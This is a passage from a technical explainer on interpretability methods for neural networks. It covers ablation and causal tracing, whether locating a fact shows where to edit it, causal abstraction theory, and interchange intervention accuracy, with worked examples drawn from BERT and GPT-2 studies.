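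In a case of preemption, Mueller expects single ablations to find the first component but miss its backup. This is right if the backup is partial, as in Chinchilla. If the backup were perfect, ablating the first component would leave the output unchanged, so single ablations would miss that component too.

When either of two causes is enough to produce an effect (overdetermination), ablating them one at a time detects neither. Suppose B equals A₁ + A₂ but cannot exceed 1, and both A₁ and A₂ are 1. Ablating either one leaves B at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a case in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

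Testing every combination would solve the problem, but 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ sets. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. Vig and colleagues used one for attention heads, adding at each step the head that most increased the joint effect. But under pure overdetermination, a greedy search that uses ablations has no basis for its first choice, because no single ablation has any effect.

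Backups are easier to find, because researchers can ablate the components already known to matter and then look for others that have begun to affect the output. Mueller also recommends using more varied prompts, since components that usually act together may act separately on some of them. He also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

A component can also matter without affecting the final output. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made her duck, and ducking saved her life, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller argues that such chains should be common in networks, since a unit usually affects the output by many routes besides the one under study.

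The remedy is to measure the effect on an intermediate component. Earlier researchers had found a unit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that helped to continue numbered lists, but their diagram of the mechanism showed no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that unit's activation as the outcome and found a chain from units that respond to particular numbers, to units that respond to sequences of numbers, to units that respond to increasing sequences. Including every such local effect would make the diagram unreadable, so a researcher still has to decide which ones to keep.

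### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation and injection bear on different claims. An activation is necessary for an output, in a given run, if replacing the activation removes the output. It is sufficient if inserting it into a run without the output produces the output. Two simple rules show how these come apart:

| Rule for B | Both on: switch A₁ off | Both off: switch A₁ on |
|---|---|---|
| B is on if A₁ or A₂ is on | B stays on, so A₁ is not necessary | B comes on, so A₁ is sufficient |
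| B is on only if A₁ and A₂ are both on | B goes off, so A₁ is necessary | B stays off, so A₁ is not sufficient |

A researcher who only ablates will miss A₁ under the "or" rule, and one who only injects will miss it under the "and" rule, so Mueller recommends doing both.

Causal tracing tests sufficiency, because it restores one activation in a run where the model no longer produces the answer. A large tracing effect doesn't show that an ordinary run would fail without that activation. The ten attention heads in GPT-2 were likewise sufficient for the bias effect, but other heads might also be able to produce it. The ablations of Chinchilla tested necessity, but backup layers compensated for the ablated ones, which therefore looked less necessary than their direct contributions suggested.

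Both properties depend on the rest of the run and on the replacement value. Inserting an activation may produce the effect only because other parts of the run also contribute to it. Testing whether a group of components is sufficient without the others requires keeping the group and ablating everything else.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning for ROME, a method that alters the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer. They chose layer 6 in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, based on averaged tracing results.

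Hase and colleagues tested the reasoning fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME at nine different layers to insert a false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

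For many facts, the largest tracing effects were outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

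ROME's scores averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in scores on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt, the task most like tracing.

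Their explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry the fact during a run, while an edit can succeed anywhere that allows the model to override that fact. A successful edit shows that a suitable change at that place is sufficient for the new answer, but not that the place was necessary for the old answer or that a change elsewhere would have worked less well.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened this point by studying how truthfully Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and then added a fixed amount to their activations. Editing the selected heads this way worked much better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch then optimized the edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads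 now worked about as well as retraining across the whole model, but editing random sets of 16 often worked equally well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective when edited alone, and none of the five had scored highly on the probes.

The earlier advantage of the selected heads therefore came at least partly from a weak editing method. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports better edits than other methods that first locate a fact and then change it. Better edits are a good reason to use the method, but since they can also depend on how the edit is made, they are only weak evidence that the model stores the fact in those neurons.

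*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that the relation between tracing effects and editing success differed between them. Across layers, the correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream continued to work well in layers where tracing effects had declined. Two other ways of locating facts closely agreed with causal tracing in both models, so faulty tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream.

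The 0.98 comes from comparing layers, whereas the −0.13 in Hase and colleagues comes from comparing different facts at the same layer, so the two results don't conflict. Tracing may identify a generally good range of layers to edit in some models without showing where to edit a particular fact.

Researchers who edit models still use causal tracing, which *EngramEdit* (2026) describes as a way to identify the layer to edit or to justify a fixed choice of layer. Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple facts with a subject, a relation and an answer, which are the easiest kind of knowledge to edit and score. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that the patterns may not carry over to other kinds of learning.

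## When a simple algorithm is a correct causal description of a network

Patching and editing experiments show which parts of a network can change its output, but not what those parts compute. The claim that certain units compute x + y equates a variable in an algorithm with some combination of activations. To test this claim, a researcher must set that combination to a new value, which can usually be done in several ways. Spirtes and Scheines describe the problems this ambiguity can cause in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004).

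### Several ways to set one variable

Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. With invented numbers, let a patient's risk of heart disease in per cent be:

risk = 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL

Suppose LDL is 120 and HDL is 50, so total cholesterol is 170, and the risk is 12. Setting the total to 190 has no single effect on risk, because different diets can reach that total. A diet that raises LDL by 20 increases the risk to 14, one that raises HDL by 20 reduces it to 8, and one that raises LDL by 40 and lowers HDL by 20 increases it to 20.

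Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if the value it gives to a variable leaves open the values of the underlying causes. In their example, LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either high or low, so a medium total can mean high LDL with low HDL, where the probability of heart disease is 0.8, or the reverse, where it is 0.1. A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem, because its data would show only the effect of the drug or diet the researchers used, and not that another way of reaching the same total has a different effect. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, report that early diet experiments reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol.

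Ambiguity about how a variable is set does not matter if every way of setting it has the same effect. Let Y = A + B and S = A + B. Setting S to 9 makes Y equal 9, whether A = 4 and B = 5 or A = 9 and B = 0. But a variable equal to 2A will be 8 in the first case and 18 in the second. A combination of variables can thus have a definite effect on one variable and an indefinite effect on another. Spirtes and Scheines give a second cholesterol model in which a medium total cholesterol level always leads to a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Its effect on another disease, which only HDL causes, still depends on how the total came about.

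These harmless cases conflict with the Faithfulness condition. Once we know S, learning A gives no further information about Y, even though A causes Y. The arrows from A and B to Y don't entail this independence, so the Faithfulness condition rules it out. Spirtes and Scheines had to modify the condition because its original form excludes exactly the combinations that summarise their parts well.

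The same question arises for a network that stores x in one unit and y in another. If later layers only ever add the two activations, what the network would do if x + y were 9 has a definite answer. It may not have one if some later unit uses x alone, because the network's output could then differ between pairs of x and y that sum to 9.

### From macrovariables to exact transformations

One response is to choose combinations of variables by their effects. In the cholesterol example, LDL − 2 × HDL is a better variable than total cholesterol. The patient's value is 20, and setting it to 40 gives a risk of 14 whether we raise LDL to 140 or lower HDL to 40.

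Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, developed an algorithm that builds such "macro-variables" from large arrays of detailed measurements. According to *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), Chalupka and colleagues then applied the approach to wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid across the equatorial Pacific. They looked for one variable that summarises the winds and another that summarises the temperatures. They required that setting the wind variable have a well-defined effect on the temperature variable, whichever individual wind speeds produced the setting. One of the resulting temperature states corresponded to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that meteorologists had defined by other means.

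Rubenstein and colleagues extended the idea from single variables to whole models. A researcher chooses a set of interventions on a detailed model and a function that maps each detailed state to a high-level state. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if the researcher can match each of these interventions to a high-level intervention that produces the same probabilities for the high-level variables. Every high-level intervention must also match at least one of the detailed interventions, so that it can be carried out.

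Averages provide an example. Leaving out random influences, let two causes W₁ and W₂ affect two variables:

Z₁ = W₁ + 2W₂
Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂

W₁ and W₂ each contribute three times their value to the sum of Z₁ and Z₂, so the average of the Zs is three times the average of the Ws. Setting the average of the Ws to 4 makes the average of the Zs 12, whether W₁ and W₂ are 4 and 4 or 8 and 0. If we change the second rule to Z₂ = 5W₁ + W₂, the average of the Zs is 18 in the first case and 24 in the second, so the averages no longer form a causal model of their own.

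The result also depends on which interventions the researcher includes. Setting W₁ alone leaves the average to vary with W₂, so no high-level intervention corresponds to it. Rubenstein and colleagues have to exclude this intervention, and they stress that their examples would no longer be exact if the set of interventions were larger.

They also require the pairing of interventions to preserve order. If adding a step to one detailed intervention produces another, the same must be true of the high-level interventions paired with them. Suppose X₁ is normally 1, X₂ varies at random, and the high-level variable S is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes S equal to 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes S equal to 0. The second detailed intervention adds a step to the first, but "set S to 0" contradicts "set S to 1". The requirement therefore excludes this pairing, even when all the probabilities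 match.

### Why matching probabilities are not enough

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is still too permissive, partly because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between models. In the earlier model A the treatment does nothing, while in model C it saves some patients and kills others. Model A is nevertheless an exact transformation of model C, because the two give the same probabilities under every intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a high-level model passes although it has lost a causal link.

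Beckers and Halpern therefore require each setting of the outside variables in the detailed model to have a counterpart in the high-level model that responds in the same way to every intervention. Some patients in model C survive if treated and die if not. Model A contains no such patients, so it fails as a high-level model of C.

Beckers and Halpern also object that Rubenstein and colleagues let the researcher choose the pairing of interventions separately from the translation of states. Beckers and Halpern instead derive the pairing from the translation. An intervention on the detailed model has a high-level partner only if the states it leaves possible translate into exactly the states that some high-level intervention leaves possible.

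For example, they describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model records only the number of "yes" votes in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group, with 20 of them as "yes", corresponds to setting that group's count to 20. Making one particular voter say "yes" only ensures that the count is at least 1, and no high-level intervention has that effect. According to Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Massidda and colleagues later covered changes to part of a group by using soft interventions, which replace a variable's rule instead of fixing its value.

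The strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, constructive abstraction, assigns each high-level variable its own group of detailed variables, as in the voter example. They expected it to be the most useful in practice, and research on neural networks has mostly built on it.

### Two routes to the same state

For a network, the detailed model consists of the equations for its activations, and the high-level model is the proposed algorithm. An invented network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9:

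A = 2x + 2y + z
B = x + y + z
C = x + y + 3z
D = x + y + 2z
F = 2A − 2B + C − D
G = A − B + 2C − 2D
output = (F + G) / 3

Every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before it, and none of the weights is zero. The wiring doesn't suggest any particular order of addition. The proposed algorithm is:

s := x + y
w := z
output := s + w

The alignment, or stated match between the two, assigns A and B to s, whose value is A − B, and C and D to w, whose value is C − D. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to F or G.

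An alignment determines two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For example, ω translates setting A to 26 and B to 17 into setting s to 9. Setting A alone has no translation, because A − B would then depend on the input.

Geiger and colleagues state the condition for a correct high-level model in one equation:

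τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), and I is an intervention on the network. L_I is the network under that intervention, and "Solve" stands for the values of all its variables after the computation finishes. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω translates.

Giving the network an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables. Let I consist of supplying the input (1, 2, 3) and setting A to 26 and B to 17, the values these units have on the input (4, 5, 8). There are two ways to get from this intervention to a state of the algorithm:

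1. Run the network, then translate the result. C is 12 and D is 9, so F is 21, G is 15 and the output is 12. Translating gives s = 9, w = 3 and an output of 12.
2. Translate the intervention, then run the algorithm. The translated intervention supplies (1, 2, 3) and sets s to 9. The algorithm then gives w = 3 and an output of 12.

Papers on the subject usually draw this as a square, with the intervention on the network in one corner and the final state of the algorithm in the opposite corner. Two routes connect these corners, each along two sides of the square. The diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same state for every intervention. All the variables of the algorithm have to agree, including s, w and the output.

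Total cholesterol fails this test. LDL of 140 with HDL of 50 and LDL of 120 with HDL of 70 both give a total of 190, but the detailed model gives a risk of 14 in one case and 8 in the other. A high-level model can assign only one risk to a total of 190, so it must disagree with the detailed model in at least one case. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore suggest that ambiguous manipulations come from using an inexact transformation.

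### Dropping, grouping and merging

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment can be decomposed into three operations: dropping variables, grouping those that remain, and merging the values of each group. Applying these operations to the invented network turns its dense connections into the algorithm's sparse structure.

We first drop F and G and connect the output directly to the units that feed them. Substituting their equations gives:

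output = A − B + C − D

Next we treat the pair (A, B) as one variable and the pair (C, D) as another. Each pair still depends on all three inputs, so the graph remains dense.

Merging values removes the remaining connections. Across the thousand possible inputs, the pair (A, B) takes 190 different values, one for each combination of x + y and z. We merge pairs with the same difference A − B into a single value of s, which leaves 19 values, from 0 to 18. If z changes from 3 to 8 while x and y stay at 1 and 2, the pair changes from (9, 6) to (14, 11), but A − B is 3 both times, so z affects the pair but not s. Similarly, x and y affect the pair (C, D) but not w. The network has 22 connections, while the algorithm's graph has five arrows: from x and y to s, from z to w, and from s and w to the output.

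We can merge these values only because later layers don't use the differences between them. A and B carry information about z, but the rest of the network subtracts it out. We can't do the same with the earlier adder, whose unit stored 10 × (x + y) + z, because its later layers also read z from that unit. If we merged the activations 93 and 98, which both stand for x + y = 9, setting x + y to 9 would be ambiguous, just as setting total cholesterol is.

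Geiger and colleagues connect this operation with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson colour caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Merging all shades of red into one value gives a description that correctly contrasts red with other colours.

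Their main example for networks is a larger one, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then whether the two results are the same. Geiger and colleagues chose a network's weights by hand to carry out this algorithm. They assigned four of the eight units in its first hidden layer to the first pair's result and the other four to the second pair's, and dropped the later hidden units.

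For the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. Copying the second group's activations from an input whose second pair matches switches both the network and the algorithm to "true". With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of an input with one source of copied activations, and 531,441 with two. Geiger and colleagues report that the equation holds for all of them. Zero weights in this network's first layer keep the two pairs separate there, but a sparse algorithm can be correct even without such zeros, as the invented adder shows.

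Grouping units from several layers into one variable can create loops. If one unit feeds a second and the second feeds a third, a variable that combines the first and third both affects the second and depends on it. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows this, but the resulting algorithm no longer runs from input to output in a fixed order.

Not every abstraction assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, any abstraction that allows all interventions on the high-level model would do so. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents abstractions that do not. In neural networks, several high-level variables often share the same units. Geiger and colleagues handle this by re-describing the activations with new variables, much as a number can be described by its digits, and then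 grouping those variables. Their definition does not limit how complicated the re-description may be, so one could object that almost any algorithm can be made to fit the network.

### What the condition adds to equal outputs

Supplying an input is an intervention, so a high-level model with the right outputs already satisfies part of the condition. If the model has only an input and an output, this is the whole condition. "Output = x + y + z" is therefore a correct high-level model of every network that adds three numbers. It is also a correct simplification of the algorithm with s and w, because two exact transformations applied in sequence form an exact transformation. The longer algorithm is a stronger claim because it also specifies what happens when someone changes the intermediate values.

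Two algorithms that always return the same sum can differ on this point:

| | Adds x and y first | Adds y and z first |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | s := x + y; output := s + z | t := y + z; output := x + t |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Intermediate value for (4, 5, 8) | s = 9 | t = 13 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) with that value inserted | 12 | 14 |

In the invented network, copying the values of A and B from the run on (4, 5, 8) into the run on (1, 2, 3) produced 12. This is consistent with the claim that the two units carry x + y. If they had carried y + z, as the other algorithm requires, the output would have been 14.

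Some swaps produce the same output in both algorithms. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, s is 9 and t is 11, and both algorithms return 12. This happens whenever x and z change by the same amount from one input to the other, which is true of 6.7% of all pairs of inputs. The definition requires agreement under every intervention, so a single intervention under which the algorithms disagree shows that they are different causal models.

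Methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs cannot make such distinctions. LIME, a popular tool for explaining predictions, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one in question. The simple model may be a decision tree, whose intermediate steps look like a mechanism. But LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same outputs, whatever happens inside them. Its designers consider this an advantage because it lets the method work for every kind of model. Geiger and colleagues argue that LIME therefore provides no meaningful information about the causal structure between input and output.

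It is easy to overlook how much the condition demands, and one of Geiger and colleagues' own examples falls short of it. The network computes the larger of two positive numbers:

Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
Y₃ = x₁ + x₂
output = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) / 2

For the input (5, 3), the three hidden units have values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop Y₃, group Y₁ with Y₂, and merge the group's values so that they show only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting algorithm returns x₁ if so and x₂ otherwise. They present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, and the two do give the same output for every input.

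The network and the algorithm disagree when someone sets the merged variable directly. On the input (1, 7), Y₁ is 0 and Y₂ is 6. Copying both values into the run on (5, 3) gives an output of (0 + 6 + 8) / 2 = 7. The matching intervention sets the algorithm's comparison to "x₁ is smaller than x₂", so the algorithm returns x₂, which is 3. Because the results differ, the algorithm is not a correct description of how the network finds the larger number.

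The merging went too far, because the output depends on the size of the difference between the inputs as well as on which input is larger. A better choice is to merge only those values of Y₁ and Y₂ that have the same sum, d. The algorithm is then:

d := the difference between x₁ and x₂, ignoring its sign
output := (x₁ + x₂ + d) / 2

Setting d to 6 on the input (5, 3) makes the algorithm output 7, the same as the network's output. So the network adds half of the numbers' difference to half of their sum, rather than comparing the numbers and selecting one.

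### When the match is only approximate

Trained networks rarely satisfy an exact equation for every intervention, and the same is true of most systems scientists study. Beckers and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which is slightly wrong for real gases but extremely useful for predicting how they respond to changes. The El Niño model was also only approximately right. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the results of the two routes are, and they score a whole model by the largest distance that any intervention produces.

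Geiger and colleagues generalise this by letting the researcher choose how to measure the distance between two states, how much weight to give each intervention, and whether to report the average, the maximum or some other summary. One such measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

These choices can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the translation keeps only each number's last digit. The high-level model adds the two last digits and keeps the whole sum. For 47 and 25, the low-level sum is 72, which translates into 2, but the high-level model gives 7 + 5 = 12. The distance is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 have a distance of 10, so the average is 4.5 and the maximum is 10.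 If every number in the test ended in a digit from 0 to 4, the average and the maximum would both be 0.

If an algorithm agrees with a network after 999 of 1,000 interventions, its average agreement is almost perfect, but its worst-case agreement is no better than that of an algorithm that never agrees. Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on what the description is used for. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input, while a looser match is acceptable on others.

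## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal states

Nobody knows in advance which activation a trained network uses for "x + y = 9", so a researcher cannot simply set x + y to 9 inside it. An interchange intervention avoids this difficulty by running the network on an input where x + y is 9 and copying the resulting activation into a run on another input. The full procedure is:

1. Propose an algorithm and pick one of its intermediate variables.
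2. Choose an alignment, by stating which place in the network is supposed to carry this variable.
3. Run the network on a source input and store the activation at that place.
4. Run the network on a base input, overwrite the activation at that place with the stored one, and let the later layers run as usual.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Compute the variable from the source input, insert its value into the run on the base input, and compute the output.
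6. Compare the two outputs, then repeat steps 3 to 5 with other pairs of inputs.

The comparison usually covers only the outputs, although an exact abstraction also requires the intermediate variables to agree.

### Reading the result of a swap

A researcher might claim that one unit of the three-number adder carries x + y. With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), the algorithm computes 4 + 5 = 9 from the source, adds the base's 3 and returns 12. If the claim is correct, copying the unit's activation from the source run into the base run should change the network's output from 6 to 12.

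Other outputs would count against the claim in different ways. If the output stays at 6, either the network doesn't use the unit or another part of the network compensates for the change. An output of 15, the source's sum, suggests that the unit carries all three numbers, while an output of 9 suggests that it carries only one.

An output of 12 would fit y + z or x + z equally well, since this source raises every number by 3. The source (2, 4, 7) is a better choice, because the numbers rise by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these gives a different total:

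| What the unit contributes to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

An output that isn't in the table can also be informative. If the source is (2, 4, 7) and the output is 7.5, halfway between 6 and 9, the unit might carry half of x + y and another unit the rest.

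Even a well-chosen pair of inputs tests the claim for only one combination of values. The adder's thousand possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and the network is small enough that a researcher can run them all.

### Noun relations in BERT

Language models have far too many possible inputs for that. In a 2020 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues used 2,678 sentence pairs, 1,202 of which contained "not". Before training on any negated pairs, BERT judged 94.4% of the pairs without "not" correctly but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was almost always ignoring the negation. After extra training, it reached 90.0% on negated pairs whose nouns had not appeared in that training. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT now followed the natural algorithm, which works out the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if "not" is present.

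In one of their illustrations, both sentences in the base pair contain "not", and the first has the noun "trees" where the second has "elms". The first sentence entails the second, because something that isn't true of any trees isn't true of elms either. The source pair has no "not", its nouns are "pugs" and "dogs", and its first sentence also entails its second. If a place in the network carries the noun relation, the swap gives the later layers a relation in which the second noun is broader than the first. The "not" in the base reverses this, so the output should become "no entailment". This is a good test because the output would stay at "entailment" if the place had no effect or carried the finished answer.

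They considered the 36 places they had already probed, which are BERT's 12 layers at each of three positions (the two nouns and a marker at the start of the text). Swapping between all pairs of examples takes about 7 million runs for a single place and more than 250 million for all 36. They therefore ran a random sample of swaps at every place, then did the full 7 million runs at the most promising one, the third layer at the noun in the second sentence.

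The network did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, so the researchers looked for subsets on which it did. They drew a graph with one point for each example and joined two points if swaps in both directions gave the outputs the algorithm predicts. A subset passes if all its points are joined to each other. Finding the largest such subset is computationally infeasible, but a step-by-step search found separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In the largest of these, the network's outputs matched the algorithm's predictions for all 9,506 ordered pairs of different examples.

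Each subset had to contain both noun relations. If the second noun were broader in every example, no swap would change the algorithm's output, so even a part of the network with no effect on the network's output would pass the test.

Could subsets of this size arise by chance? If each pair of examples agreed with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the expected number of passing subsets with k members would be:

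(number of ways to choose k of 2,678 examples) × (1/2)^(k(k − 1)/2)

For subsets of more than 20 examples this is below 10⁻⁸, so the swaps were not simply scrambling the output.

This comparison doesn't rule out other systematic reasons for the swaps to succeed. For example, the place might record only whether the second noun is a general word like "dog" or a specific one like "pug". If each noun in a subset is always the broader or always the narrower of its pair, swapping this information would give the same outputs as swapping the noun relation. A base with "pugs" and "dogs" and a source with "animals" and "dogs" would help to separate the two explanations, because the second noun is the same but the relation is reversed.

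The result shows only that, for some groups of sentences, this location plays the role of the algorithm's variable. The four subsets contain 245 examples, or 9% of the dataset, and swaps between examples from different subsets need not agree with the algorithm. The largest subset covers only 13 of the 69 nouns by which Geiger and colleagues grouped the examples. They see this as a sign that the subset reflects a coherent area of meaning, but it also means that the result may not extend to other nouns.

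The study also doesn't show that BERT departs from the algorithm on the remaining 91%. Geiger and colleagues point out that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, or in only part of an activation vector, whereas they swapped whole vectors. They add that their search could have missed larger subsets.

### Sentences with several quantifiers

The algorithm in the 2020 study has a single intermediate variable. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied sentences that contain several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". The algorithm for these sentences is tree-shaped. It first relates matching words in a pair of sentences, then combines these relations into relations between phrases, and finally into a relation between the sentences. Each intermediate relation is a variable that a researcher can try to find in a network.

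They compared BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. BERT judged 88.5% of the test examples correctly and the LSTM 46.3%. They swapped internal states across one million ordered pairs of examples and again measured success by the size of the largest subset whose members all agreed with one another. By this measure, BERT followed parts of the tree, while the LSTM showed none of its structure.

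The swaps narrowed down where BERT uses the relation between noun phrases, because a swap succeeds only where the later layers use that relation in the way the algorithm requires. The study's probes did not narrow this down, because they succeeded almost everywhere.

The contrast between BERT and the LSTM is harder to interpret. The algorithm gives the right answer for every example, so a network that is wrong on more than half of them cannot be following it on every example. Comparing two equally accurate networks would be more informative, because the swaps could then reveal a difference that isn't visible in their answers.

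Requiring every pair in a subset to agree is also very strict. If 90% of all pairs agree and the failures are scattered at random, the largest subset without a failure among 1,000 examples would have only about 70 members. A small subset can therefore mean either that an algorithm is mostly wrong or that it is mostly right with scattered exceptions.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

An average tolerates scattered exceptions. Let N be the number of inputs. Write Network(b, s) for the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and Algorithm(b, s) for the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is:

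IIA = (1/N²) × sum over all b and s of [Network(b, s) = Algorithm(b, s)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives the version for k variables, each with its own source, which averages over Nᵏ⁺¹ combinations of inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA to measure how well an algorithm explains a network.

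Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. If the source and base are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output, as Geiger and colleagues note.

High accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes two truth values and gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on 6 of the 32 swaps, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

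### Which pairs to test

Whether 81.25% is a good score depends on the task. Suppose the correct output is "true" only if both inputs are true, and the algorithm stores each input in its own variable before combining them. Swapping the first variable should change the output only if the base's second value is "true" and the base and source have different first values, which holds for 4 of the 16 pairs. A place with no effect on the output would therefore score 75%. A place that carries the finished answer would also score 75%, because copying the source's answer gives the wrong result for only 4 pairs.

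More generally, let c be the share of swaps that should change the output. Then:

IIA = (1 − c) × (success rate when the output should stay the same) + c × (success rate when it should change)

If the network is correct on the base inputs, a place without any effect succeeds on all the swaps that should leave the output alone and fails on all the others, so its score is 1 − c. The same network can therefore receive very different scores depending on which pairs the researcher selects:

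| Share of swaps that should change the output | IIA of a place with no effect | IIA of a place that succeeds on 60% of these swaps and on all others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% |

The most important pairs are those where the swap should change the output, because swapping a state that has no effect fails on all of them. Pairs where the output should stay the same are still needed because, in a task with only two possible outputs, a swap that always reverses the output would pass every pair of the first kind. Reporting the success rate for each kind separately is therefore more informative than combining them.

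In the best pairs, the output the algorithm predicts after the swap differs from the original outputs for both the base and the source. In the adder, for example, the base (1, 2, 3) sums to 6 and the source (2, 4, 7) sums to 13, but the predicted output after the swap is 9. The example with elms and pugs also has this property.

An IIA should also be compared with the score of a place that has no effect, which is calculated simply by comparing the network's unaltered output with the algorithm's prediction. For the adder and the claim about x + y, this score is 6.7% over all pairs of inputs. A unit that carries the whole sum would score 10%, because it gives the right output whenever z is the same in base and source. An IIA of 80% would thus be strong, though imperfect, evidence for the adder, but in the task with two truth values it would barely exceed the 75% scored by a place with no effect.

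### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

An intermediate score could mean that an algorithm is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed the graph from the 2020 study into a method for telling these cases apart. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the algorithm. They join two inputs if swaps in both directions succeed, then look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. The inputs left over form a final group.

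The method selects groups by their results, so a high score within a group partly reflects that selection. Li and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary between the groups applies beyond the inputs they examined.

Their first experiment used the small version of GPT-2, which they trained on sequences of six symbols. Call the following three conditions A, B and C:

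A: the third symbol differs from the fifth
B: the first symbol differs from the sixth
C: the second symbol equals the fourth

The correct answer is "(A and B) or C". Each condition holds half the time, and the network answered 99.7% of test sequences correctly.

Li and colleagues deliberately began with a poor hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. A procedure that learns alignments found a place in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78 for this variable. The graph at that place split into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true or false. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so a place that carries only C looks as if it carries the answer.

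The score fits this diagnosis. If a place carries only C, swaps between two inputs in the same group always succeed, and swaps between groups succeed half the time. Since 62.5% of pairs lie within a group, the expected IIA is 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.81. A place with no effect would score about 0.53.

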